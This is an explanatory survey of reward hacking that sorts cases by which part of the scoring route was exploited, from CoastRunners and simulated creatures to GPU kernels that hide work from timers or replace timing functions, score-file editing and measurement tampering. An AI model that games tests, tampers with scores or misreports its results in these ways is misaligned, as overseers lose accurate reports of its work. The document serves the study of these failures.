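# Reward hacking cases sorted by the boundary the solution crossed

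## What is reward hacking, and what boundaries can a solution cross?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system gets a high score in a way that its designers did not intend and would reject. The term is from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing what to do in each situation is called its policy. Over many attempts, training makes actions that led to high reward more likely, which pushes the policy towards the highest total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for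 breaking it. A system can also hack a score that people use only to test it, not to train it.

Designers can rarely compute what they want. Nobody has a formula for a clean office, so designers pick something countable that usually goes along with one, such as the number of messes a camera can see. That stand-in is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers care about, and it may exist only in their heads. Sometimes they can measure the true goal, but agents reach it too rarely to learn from it. Dharna and colleagues recount that winning the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, without attempting the rest of the dungeon.

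The words "would reject" matter because many unintended solutions are welcome. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so surprising that some onlookers suspected an operator's mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and Go players have since adopted it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place that move and bad shortcuts on a single spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Whether a solution is a hack therefore depends on what the designers wanted, which they often work out only after seeing the result.

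### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares policies by their expected return, the total reward a policy collects on average (later rewards usually count for somewhat less). Every policy π has two such figures, J₁(π) under the proxy and J₂(π) under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, for which

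J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

Suppose an office has ten messes each evening, and a robot earns a point for every mess that is out of the camera's view by morning. The designers want the messes gone. Under policy A, the robot scrubs away seven messes. Under policy B, it scrubs away one and covers the other nine with rugs.

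| Policy | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| A: scrub | 7 | 7 |
| B: scrub one, cover nine | 10 | 1 |

Moving from A to B raises the proxy return by three and lowers the true return by six, so the proxy is hackable. But hackability depends on which policies are available. If the building had no rugs and the robot could only scrub more or less, every point it gained on camera would be a mess actually removed, and the same proxy would be unhackable.

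Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built almost this situation in software, using a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a bin, and a simple sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin. A policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries. The 0.1 gap is within the noise, so the sensor gave no reason to prefer delivering dirt over covering it, and covering takes one action while delivery takes several. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's count, and it learned to cover dirt and delivered none.

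A proxy that no policy can hack is very hard to find. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, including ones that act partly at random, such a proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. If we treat those frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each reward function sets a direction in which return increases. Unless the proxy and the true reward set the same direction, some small change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Because every policy is allowed, the agent can make that change.

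More proxies are unhackable when the list of policies is finite. Suppose a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, and its owner values the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's preferences. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable proxies always exist for finite lists, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a small condition missing from their theorem (the points in the picture above must not all lie on one line).

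The definition describes only whether hacking is possible. Its inventors say that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition can't be used to predict whether the policy produced by training will do well or badly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the standard is too strict to be of much use, because practically every proxy fails it. They start from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, as average car speed does with short commutes under normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under the base policy. With policy A as the base, policy B clearly meets this definition.

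The rival definition seems closer to what people mean when they call a particular result a hack, but it needs a baseline, which many reported cases lack. Because both definitions compare totals, neither shows where the fault is. Two hacks with identical totals can exploit entirely different parts of the setup.

### The route from action to score

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even an abstract reward, like the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors. A chain of physical things and programs connects an agent's action to its score. The action first changes the world, or a simulator that stands in for it. Sensors, such as a camera, a clock or a log, record the result. A human rater or an automated evaluator, such as a test suite or another AI model, then judges the record. Finally, the scoring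 and training code turns the judgement into a number, stores it, and uses it to update the agent. Not every setup has every link; a program that plays chess against itself, for example, needs no camera.

A boundary separates what the agent is meant to work on from a part of the setup that measures, judges or records its work. Amodei and colleagues used a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example in their paper. With a few added behaviors, the same robot can cross the boundary into each of these parts.

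Suppose the designers first train the robot in a simulated office, where a fault in the physics lets a bag of rubbish sink through the floor if the robot pushes hard enough. The rubbish really is gone from the simulation, and every later step on the route correctly records that. This case fits the series less neatly than the others because the agent is supposed to act inside the simulator. It crosses the boundary by relying on a fault that the real office lacks. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalises this idea by calling a model of the world exploitable if one policy beats another in the model while the reverse holds in reality. It also proves that any such case can be rewritten as a hackable pair of reward functions, which is some justification for treating simulator exploits as reward hacking.

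In the real office, the robot uses a sensor exploit: it covers messes with material its camera cannot see through. The camera works perfectly, but its images are a poor guide to the state of the floor. Amodei and colleagues imagined this trick and another in which the robot closes its eyes.

In the next version, an image classifier grades the camera's photographs from filthy to spotless, and the grade determines the score. The robot leaves the rubbish in plain view but arranges it in a pattern that the classifier grades as spotless. The photograph is accurate but the grade is wrong, so the weak point is the automated evaluator. Neural networks are known to misjudge such inputs badly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a practical limit on the robot, which is that it cannot give the classifier any image it likes and has to create a real scene that produces the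 right one.

If an office manager replaces the classifier and scores the room out of ten from the door each morning, a robot trained on those scores may learn to clean only the carpet visible from there. In the 2016 paper, the robot hides whenever people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. In both cases, the robot exploits the limits of what a human rater can see.

The manager's marks are stored in a file on a computer. If the robot gets into that computer and enters a ten, its mark no longer depends on the state of the office or the manager's opinion of it. Amodei and colleagues call this kind of reward hacking wireheading, and thought it particularly hard to avoid.

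### The sorting rule

A case's class depends on which part failed and whether the agent fooled that part or altered it. If the agent fooled the part through its normal input, the class is named after that part. The rug over the mess is a sensor case, and the well-arranged rubbish is an automated-evaluator case. If the agent altered any part of the scoring arrangement, the case goes under scoring and training code. So a robot that turns its camera to the wall is a sensor case, but one that rewires the camera to send yesterday's picture goes under scoring and training code, with the robot that edited the file.

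This classification makes sense even though a camera is not code, because fooling a part and altering it depend on different weaknesses. The rug works because of what a camera cannot perceive, so it would work even if the robot could not tamper with the camera. A sharper lens would not prevent rewiring, which depends on the robot's access to the machinery.

Some solutions cross several boundaries. In that case, the record lists all of them and names the one furthest along the route as primary. If the robot pushes rubbish out of the camera's view and then edits the score file, the record lists both crossings, with scoring and training code as the primary class. The later crossing takes precedence because it can make the earlier ones unnecessary. A robot that edits its own score doesn't need to hide rubbish. This choice is a convention, and the primary class can hide how the agent got started,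 so the full list has to stay with it.

A part that only passes along a false reading does not count as crossed. Otherwise, every trick that fools a sensor, such as hiding a mess under a rug, would also count as a code case. When a counter adds up a camera's false readings, only the sensor has failed. But if a manager watches the office through that camera and gives it a ten, the manager has also made a wrong judgement. The case then counts as crossing both the sensor and the human rater, with the human rater as primary.

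### When no boundary is crossed

In the remaining cases, every part of the route works as intended and the result is still absurd. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the developers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race.

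The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The fault lay in choosing that score as the goal, not in any deception or tampering. The boat really hit the targets, which the game's makers had designed to reappear, and the game added up the points correctly. One test is whether the people who built the part in question would call its behaviour a defect. The makers of a simulator would call it a defect if rubbish sank through the floor, but targets that come back after a few seconds are ordinary game design.

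Dharna and colleagues argue, though, that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. They conclude that designers have to judge the reward together with the environment. The categories they use for their own stories include flawed rewards and broken constraints of the environment, and they call their categories "somewhat overlapping". The boat example suggests why, because the same score might have been a good proxy on a track without the lagoon.

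The cleaning robot can go wrong in this way too. Amodei and colleagues imagine designers who notice that a robot cleans more when it uses more bleach, so they reward it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain, and its bleach use is still measured accurately. If the designers instead reward it for each mess it cleans, it may make new messes to clean. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The NetHack agents that camped among the early monsters are another example.

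### Gaming and tampering

Specification gaming, a wider term than reward hacking, means satisfying the letter of a stated goal while missing its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected around 60 examples by 2020, describe a robot arm whose task was to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, instead of stacking it. It met the written goal without tampering with how the reward was measured.

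Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the score, or its inputs, instead of doing the task. It is useful to distinguish tampering from exploiting a badly written goal, because better wording fixes a badly written goal but does little for a score file that the agent can edit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* made this distinction in 2018 and divided tampering by the component that the agent interferes with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model sees, the code that implements it, or the machine register that holds the reward. Sorting by boundary extends that idea to hacks that involve no tampering.

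The line between tampering and gaming is not firm. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward function could in principle forbid every form of it if the function's description of the world included the tampering's effects. On that view, even editing a score file exploits a gap in the specification. False sensor input, such as a picture taped over a camera lens, is also hard to classify. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, count it as both tampering and a variety of gaming.

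Current usage differs again. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting reward hacks, reserves "reward tampering" for a model that directly modifies the mechanism computing its reward, for example by overwriting a grading function so that it always returns a pass. It classifies modifying the tests as "evaluation gaming", along with hardcoding the expected answers. The boundary rule instead groups the overwritten grading function with the modified tests, because both are altered scoring parts. It puts hardcoded answers under automated evaluators, because they pass the unmodified tests without solving the task.

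## How do solutions exploit sensors?

Designers can score only what some instrument records. That record depends on the part of the world they care about and on everything else that affects the instrument. The designers hope that the agent will raise the score by improving the part they care about. In a sensor exploit, the agent changes the record without making the matching change in that part.

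An agent can change e by blocking the sensor or putting something false in front of it, as the cleaning robot did with its rug. It can also exploit a badly chosen measuring point, where the instrument measures one feature of s that can change while the rest stays the same. Finally, it can use a physical influence on the instrument that the designers didn't think to include in e.

### A bucket over the tomatoes

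*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents, includes a simple case of false input based on a suggestion by Toby Ord. The agent should water tomato plants, and it earns reward for plants that appear watered. A bucket lets it alter its observations so that every plant appears watered. The environment tracks both an observed reward, based on how the plants look, and a hidden reward, based on whether they have water. The agent never receives the hidden reward, so a gap between the two is a sign that it has used the bucket.

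Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the nine gridworlds into text and ran four language models on them without any training for the task. Each model saw the grid as characters, along with its last four steps, and chose a move, for at most 50 moves. The prompt left out the objective and the reward, partly so that the models would not recognise a well-known test. These were the mean scores for the tomatoes:

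| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao call the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observation channel. That is a fair reading of the scores, but it explains little about why the models used the bucket. Nobody had told them to water anything, so they may have entered it by chance. GPT-5-mini's 13.26 is also far below the maximum, even allowing for episodes shorter than the original ones, and an agent that had worked out the trick would probably have done better. The study reports mean scores, not the share of episodes in which a model used the bucket.

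A score can be misleading about what a model was doing. In another gridworld, which tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward that seemed to reflect good behaviour, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao checked whether the missing instructions explained the gaps, but only in a boat race modelled on the same problem as CoastRunners. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its mean hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. The Thinking version reached 48.42 without that instruction, and Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause. But the Instruct model's gain of 31 points suggests that unclear instructions were a large part of the cause for that model.

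They then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments, not including the tomatoes. Two of the four have separate observed and hidden rewards: the boat race, and a grid that punishes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Before training, the models scored badly on both rewards. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped on and off a single arrow tile in the boat race, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. On the supervisor grid, the largest model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, but the run stopped before its scores had settled.

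The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The models found the shortcut almost immediately, so the safe route never appeared among the attempts and training could not reinforce it. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and giving the models a longer history of their own moves did not help.

So training caused the gap between the two rewards, but the agent in that environment does not feed a sensor false input. Osei's cleaning grid is closer evidence about false sensor input because a trained network learned to cover dirt, although the network was not a language model.

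### The wrong point on the brick

Researchers at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) reports that the arm learned nothing when only the finished stack was rewarded, because random movements almost never produced one. The team therefore rewarded intermediate stages too. In one version, the arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for getting the brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for the stack. The team assumed that the brick could be three centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it.

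In one failure during development, which Krakovna and colleagues use to illustrate specification gaming, an arm flipped a brick because of "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". The simulator gave the position of that point correctly, and the arm didn't alter the scoring. This counts as a sensor case because the point was a poor guide to whether the arm had a grip, and because the developers themselves called it wrong. A better point would have removed the exploit.

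The same passage lists two other failures that better measurement would not have fixed. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held the brick without ever stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Both failures come from what the team chose to reward, so neither crosses a boundary.

With a physical arm, even finding the bricks' positions takes extra equipment, according to the paper. Designers who have to pay for every sensor will be tempted to measure whatever is easiest. A robotic claw similarly exploited a single viewing angle by hovering between the camera and an object, but that case is classed primarily under human raters because people judged the footage.

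### Radio waves from nearby computers

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm used something nobody would have anticipated. The algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that turns a power supply into a steady wave, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. It worked on a real board of transistors and switches, keeping the connections that scored well. Bird and Layzell had removed the capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit, to force an unusual design.

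The score rewarded any output, then closeness to the target frequency, then steadiness. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but when the researchers connected an oscilloscope, they saw a signal whose frequency jumped about. The circuit was using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, instead of oscillating itself.

The circuit could score well by using radio waves only because the equipment sampled its output for two milliseconds at a time, and the waves were stable enough over that period. The case therefore combines an unexpected input with a badly chosen measurement. A longer sample might have exposed this circuit, but circuits could still have picked up radio waves. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution on real hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". A simulated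 board would have contained no radio waves to pick up, which is a reason to expect this form of exploit mainly in physical systems.

### Clocks and counters

Agents that write software have sensors too. A clock measures how long a program took, a profiler records which operations ran and for how long, and a log records what happened. Speed scores depend entirely on these records.

Much of the evidence on how solutions exploit clocks comes from GPU kernels, small programs that do AI's heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks in which a model must write code that produces the same outputs as a reference program, but faster. The speedup is the reference program's time divided by the new program's time.

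A graphics chip can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with speedup as its reward, and 82 of its 250 programs (32.8 percent) moved work onto other streams, so the timer stopped while the chip was still calculating. The resulting 18-fold speedup was entirely artificial. Such programs can still pass the test of their outputs because it runs later, when the delayed work may have finished (*RealisticTritonBench*, 2026). Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream and added other safeguards, and their final system had a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

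In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip-maker NVIDIA had AI agents speed up 235 kernels and flagged 14.5 percent of the submissions for reward hacking. Some flagged programs hid work from the timer, which is a sensor exploit. Others replaced the timing functions, which belongs under scoring and training code because it alters the clock instead of working around it. A kernel case that the evaluator METR reported belongs there for the same reason.

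The 14.5 percent is lower than the 32.8 percent in *CUDA-L1*, but the two figures measure different things. Li and colleagues counted a single timing exploit among programs produced by training against a faulty timer, whereas Lin and colleagues counted every kind of reward hack among all their agents' submissions.

It is not always clear that an agent meant to hide anything. In one of the NVIDIA cases, the first run did the calculation and left the right answer in memory. The timed repeats did no work, but the answer was still there. This made the score false, whether or not the agent intended it. The cause was a mismatch between two software libraries over which stream to use, which an honest programmer could have overlooked.

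Profilers and counters have the same weakness as clocks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a contest between a "hacker" that attacks a scoring program and a "fixer" that repairs it. In one kernel task, a check counted the operations sent to the graphics chip. The hacker stored an answer in advance and sent a few tiny operations to satisfy the count. After five repairs, the hacker's next three attempts failed. But in a separate evaluation, the model Claude Opus found another way through, using a program that did its calculation on the computer's ordinary processor and sent only tiny operations to the graphics chip. The profiler measured only the graphics chip, so its reading was accurate but missed the calculation.

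The problem extends beyond NVIDIA's chips. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, defends against programs that hide work outside the profiled period or tamper with the profiler. These defences cover known risks and don't indicate how many cases have occurred.

Some inflated speedups involve no sensor exploit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that the usual comparison runs the reference program without a fast arithmetic mode that any user can switch on with one setting. A kernel that only switches it on appears to be a large improvement. With a fairer reference and hidden tests of correctness, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than the standard software. On the middle level of difficulty, the new reference alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The clock timed both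 programs correctly, but the designers had chosen a poor comparison, so the inflation caused by the old reference belongs with the boat race among the cases that cross no boundary.

Clock exploits are relatively easy to confirm, because anyone can rerun the same program with a better timer. Exploits of a robot's camera are harder to confirm, because a night the robot spent in an office can't be rerun and the camera may hold the only record of it.

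### Detecting tampering without a second look

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied what to do when designers have several measurements of an outcome but cannot observe the outcome itself. They use "measurement tampering" to mean subverting those measurements together, so that they all indicate success when the task has failed.

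Each of the four datasets has a trusted part, made of simple examples in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part in which they may be wrong. The goal is to separate real successes from fake ones in the untrusted part without training on the true answers for it. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

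In the simplest dataset, short Python programs represent a vault containing a diamond, a robber and a protector. Three measurements record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has overwritten the other two measurements. Under the boundary rule, the rock counts as a sensor exploit and the overwriting counts as a change to the scoring code, so the term "measurement tampering" covers more than sensor exploits.

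Another dataset consists of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI forges the website and the transaction records instead of making the money, which is the closest of these examples to an agent falsifying a log. The task in the third dataset is to determine from edits to a passage of text whether it meets some condition. The task in the last is to determine whether a function that passes its tests is correct, which is a question about automated evaluators.

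One of the detection methods learns from partial tampering, such as when an agent fools two measurements out of three and the readings disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such examples from a language model's internal representations, then used it to look for similar signs where all the readings agreed. It was the best method on the stories, though far from perfect, and it beat simple baselines on the text passages. Some simpler methods, trained only on trusted examples, did worse than guessing on the stories, where they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes.

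On the vault programs, four methods beat the baselines, but the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. No method made much progress on the computer functions. The model had trouble even predicting which tests a function would pass, and a failed tampering attempt in that dataset leaves no strong evidence of tampering.

The researchers built all of the tampering themselves, much of it from handwritten templates, rather than training an AI to do it. They warn that a method that works on the vault programs may depend on patterns that more realistic cases lack.

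## How do solutions exploit simulators?

Simulators let agents practise where real practice would be slow, expensive or dangerous. A solution exploits a simulator when it works in the simulation but would fail in the setting the simulator represents, even though the sensors correctly record what happened in the simulation and the evaluator scores it correctly. The cleaning robot whose rubbish sank through a simulated floor is an example. Many video games don't represent anything real, so their exploits have to be judged against the game the makers meant to build.

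### Energy from large time steps

Physics simulators advance time in small jumps. The simplest method, explicit Euler integration, takes the speeds and forces at the start of a jump and assumes that they stay the same until its end. Consider a weight bobbing on a frictionless spring, where x is its distance from the resting point, v is its velocity and ω measures how fast it oscillates. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, so after a jump of Δt seconds the simulator has

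x′ = x + vΔt and v′ = v − ω²xΔt.

The energy of a real spring like this is proportional to v² + ω²x² and never changes. But when we put in the simulator's new values and multiply out, the terms containing xv cancel and leave

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + (ωΔt)²)(v² + ω²x²).

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², which is always more than one. With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01, the factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps, or one simulated second, the energy has grown about 2.7 times. In the same second, the energy of a slow spring with ω = 1 grows by only one percent, while that of a fast spring with ω = 20 grows about fiftyfold. Halving the time step for the ω = 10 spring lowers the growth to about 1.65 times, so smaller steps reduce the error but don't remove it.

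An agent rewarded for speed can therefore gain it by moving something quickly back and forth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 1994, when Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to breed simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. When he bred them for swimming, some twitched small body parts rapidly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which had worked well for ordinary motion. The spring formula doesn't predict a swimmer's speed, because a swimmer has muscles and water resistance, but it shows why errors build up in fast, repeated movements.

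Some soft-bodied robots in the same collection could influence the size of the simulator's time step. To save computation, the simulator took larger steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, and the steps became so large that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. The researchers fixed this by raising the minimum body size, damping contact with the ground and adjusting the time step.

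### Failed rules in physics and game engines

Collisions are a common weak point. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk fast but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The simulator failed to stop the robot's solid legs from passing into each other. When Sims bred his creatures for jumping, they exploited a related fault. If they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw them into the air.

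Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits are relevant outside simulators because the deeper fault is a designer's false assumption. The designers of a real traffic system, they say, could just as easily assume that its software has no security holes. This is a good reason to take the cases seriously, but an exploit of a real security hole would work in reality, so it would not count as a simulator exploit.

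Solutions can also exploit failures in ordinary computer arithmetic. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and rewarded it for stopping them with little stress on the plane and pilot. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces that would have been catastrophic on a real carrier, but were so large that the number overflowed and the simulation recorded them as zero.

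Exploits can also come from something the designers allowed without thinking through the consequences. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if not, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders learned to build forts, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after about 380 million games the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the fort.

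Seekers could surf on boxes because the simulator let agents move themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker that gripped the box beneath it carried the box along. A person standing on a real box can't move it by pulling on it, because the box pulls back with equal force. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of strategy, but they also list it among the unwanted behaviours caused by inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions seem fair. The hiders learned to defend against box surfing by locking every box before building. In another exploit, hiders pushed ramps into a corner at the right angle and forced them out through the wall.

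In an earlier version of the game, which had no outer walls, hiders ran away forever while holding up a wall as a shield. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an exploit of the environment but concede that it could as easily be classified as a faulty objective. Running away would work on a real open plain, so it crosses no boundary under the test used here.

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player completes a level by hopping around a pyramid of platforms and changing the colour of each one. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolutionary method to maximise the game's score. After one agent completed the first level in a particular way, the game failed to advance to the next. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected nearly a million points by hopping about on them, when the previous record was around 24,000. The same network scored poorly in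 22 of 30 test runs with slightly different starts.

Another Q*bert agent repeatedly jumped to its death so that an enemy would follow it over the edge. Accounts differ on whether the game counted the lost life, which affects how the case is classified. Lehman and colleagues report that it didn't. That would be a bug, making the case a simulator exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who ran the experiment, write that the agent did lose a life but earned enough points from the kill to win another. If so, the rules worked as designed and the case belongs with the CoastRunners boat.

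Software that connects agents to a game can also fail. In early experiments with a benchmark based on StarCraft II, researchers rewarded teams of agents for winning small battles. The agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and won for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the handover rule. Dharna and colleagues note that if the fix had been a penalty instead, they would have called the same behaviour a flaw in the reward. The choice of fix seems a poor basis for sorting cases, because it doesn't change what the agents did.

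### Tall creatures that needed no bug

When Sims first tried to breed creatures that could walk, he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. The simulator modeled these falls correctly, since a real tower would turn its potential energy into motion in much the same way. To stop creatures from scoring well by falling, Sims had to let them settle before measuring their speed.

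Krcah ran into the same problem twice when breeding creatures to jump. He first scored the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and sometimes got motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and got top-heavy poles that tipped over and swung their feet into the air. The solutions in these cases crossed no boundary, because the fault was in what the researchers chose to reward. More accurate physics would have stopped the twitching swimmers, but it would not have prevented any of these cases.

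### Learned world models

Engineers write most physics simulators by hand, but a neural network can also serve as one if it learns from observed actions and their results to predict the next state. An agent can then train inside this world model, which often takes far fewer resources than training in the original environment. *RENEW* (2026) describes how the agent can find transitions that the model predicts wrongly and use them to collect high returns that don't carry over to the true environment.

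In the cases so far, we judge that a move would fail in reality mostly from knowledge of physics or of the game, since nobody built the swimmers. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) could check directly, because they trained an agent inside a learned model of a game and then put it into the actual game. They used a scenario of the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the time survived, up to 2,100 steps. They trained the world model on recordings of 10,000 episodes of random play.

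In initial experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in Doom. The agent had access to the model's internal state and could steer the model into situations unlike anything in the recordings, where its predictions were unreliable.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a setting called temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's predictions. A player acting at random averaged 210 in the actual game.

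| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation than the agent's results at the lowest temperature, because the agent's own movements caused the model's error. At the lowest temperature, the agent looked almost perfect in the model and did slightly worse than random play in Doom. But the model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn or exploit.

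More randomness made the model's quirks less dependable, much as randomising a hand-written simulator does, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Scores also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 around the best result of 1,092. Still, at a temperature of 1.15 the agent did better in the actual game than in the model, even though the model couldn't reliably keep track of the number of monsters. This counts against the strongest statements of the problem, such as the claim in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) that a learning algorithm "will inevitably discover" and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies.

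Theory also gives a reason to treat simulator exploits as a separate class. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a method for rewriting simulator exploits as reward hacking, but shows that no general method works in reverse. A bad score can cause problems that no faulty model of the world would reproduce.

### Simulated users, tools and games

Language model agents are also trained in simulated settings, where another model may play a customer and a refund tool may change only a simulated database. If the simulated customer drops its complaint after any confident apology, the agent could learn to apologise and never issue the refund, which would fail with most real customers. A simulated customer that also rates the conversation is an automated evaluator as well, so the case crosses both boundaries. Simulated tools also carry the opposite risk, since models have attacked real systems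 that they mistook for simulated ones.

Program-controlled opponents have had exploitable limits for decades. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, in which one evolved player opened with a move an enormous distance away. The move would have wasted a turn against a person, but the opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and forfeited.

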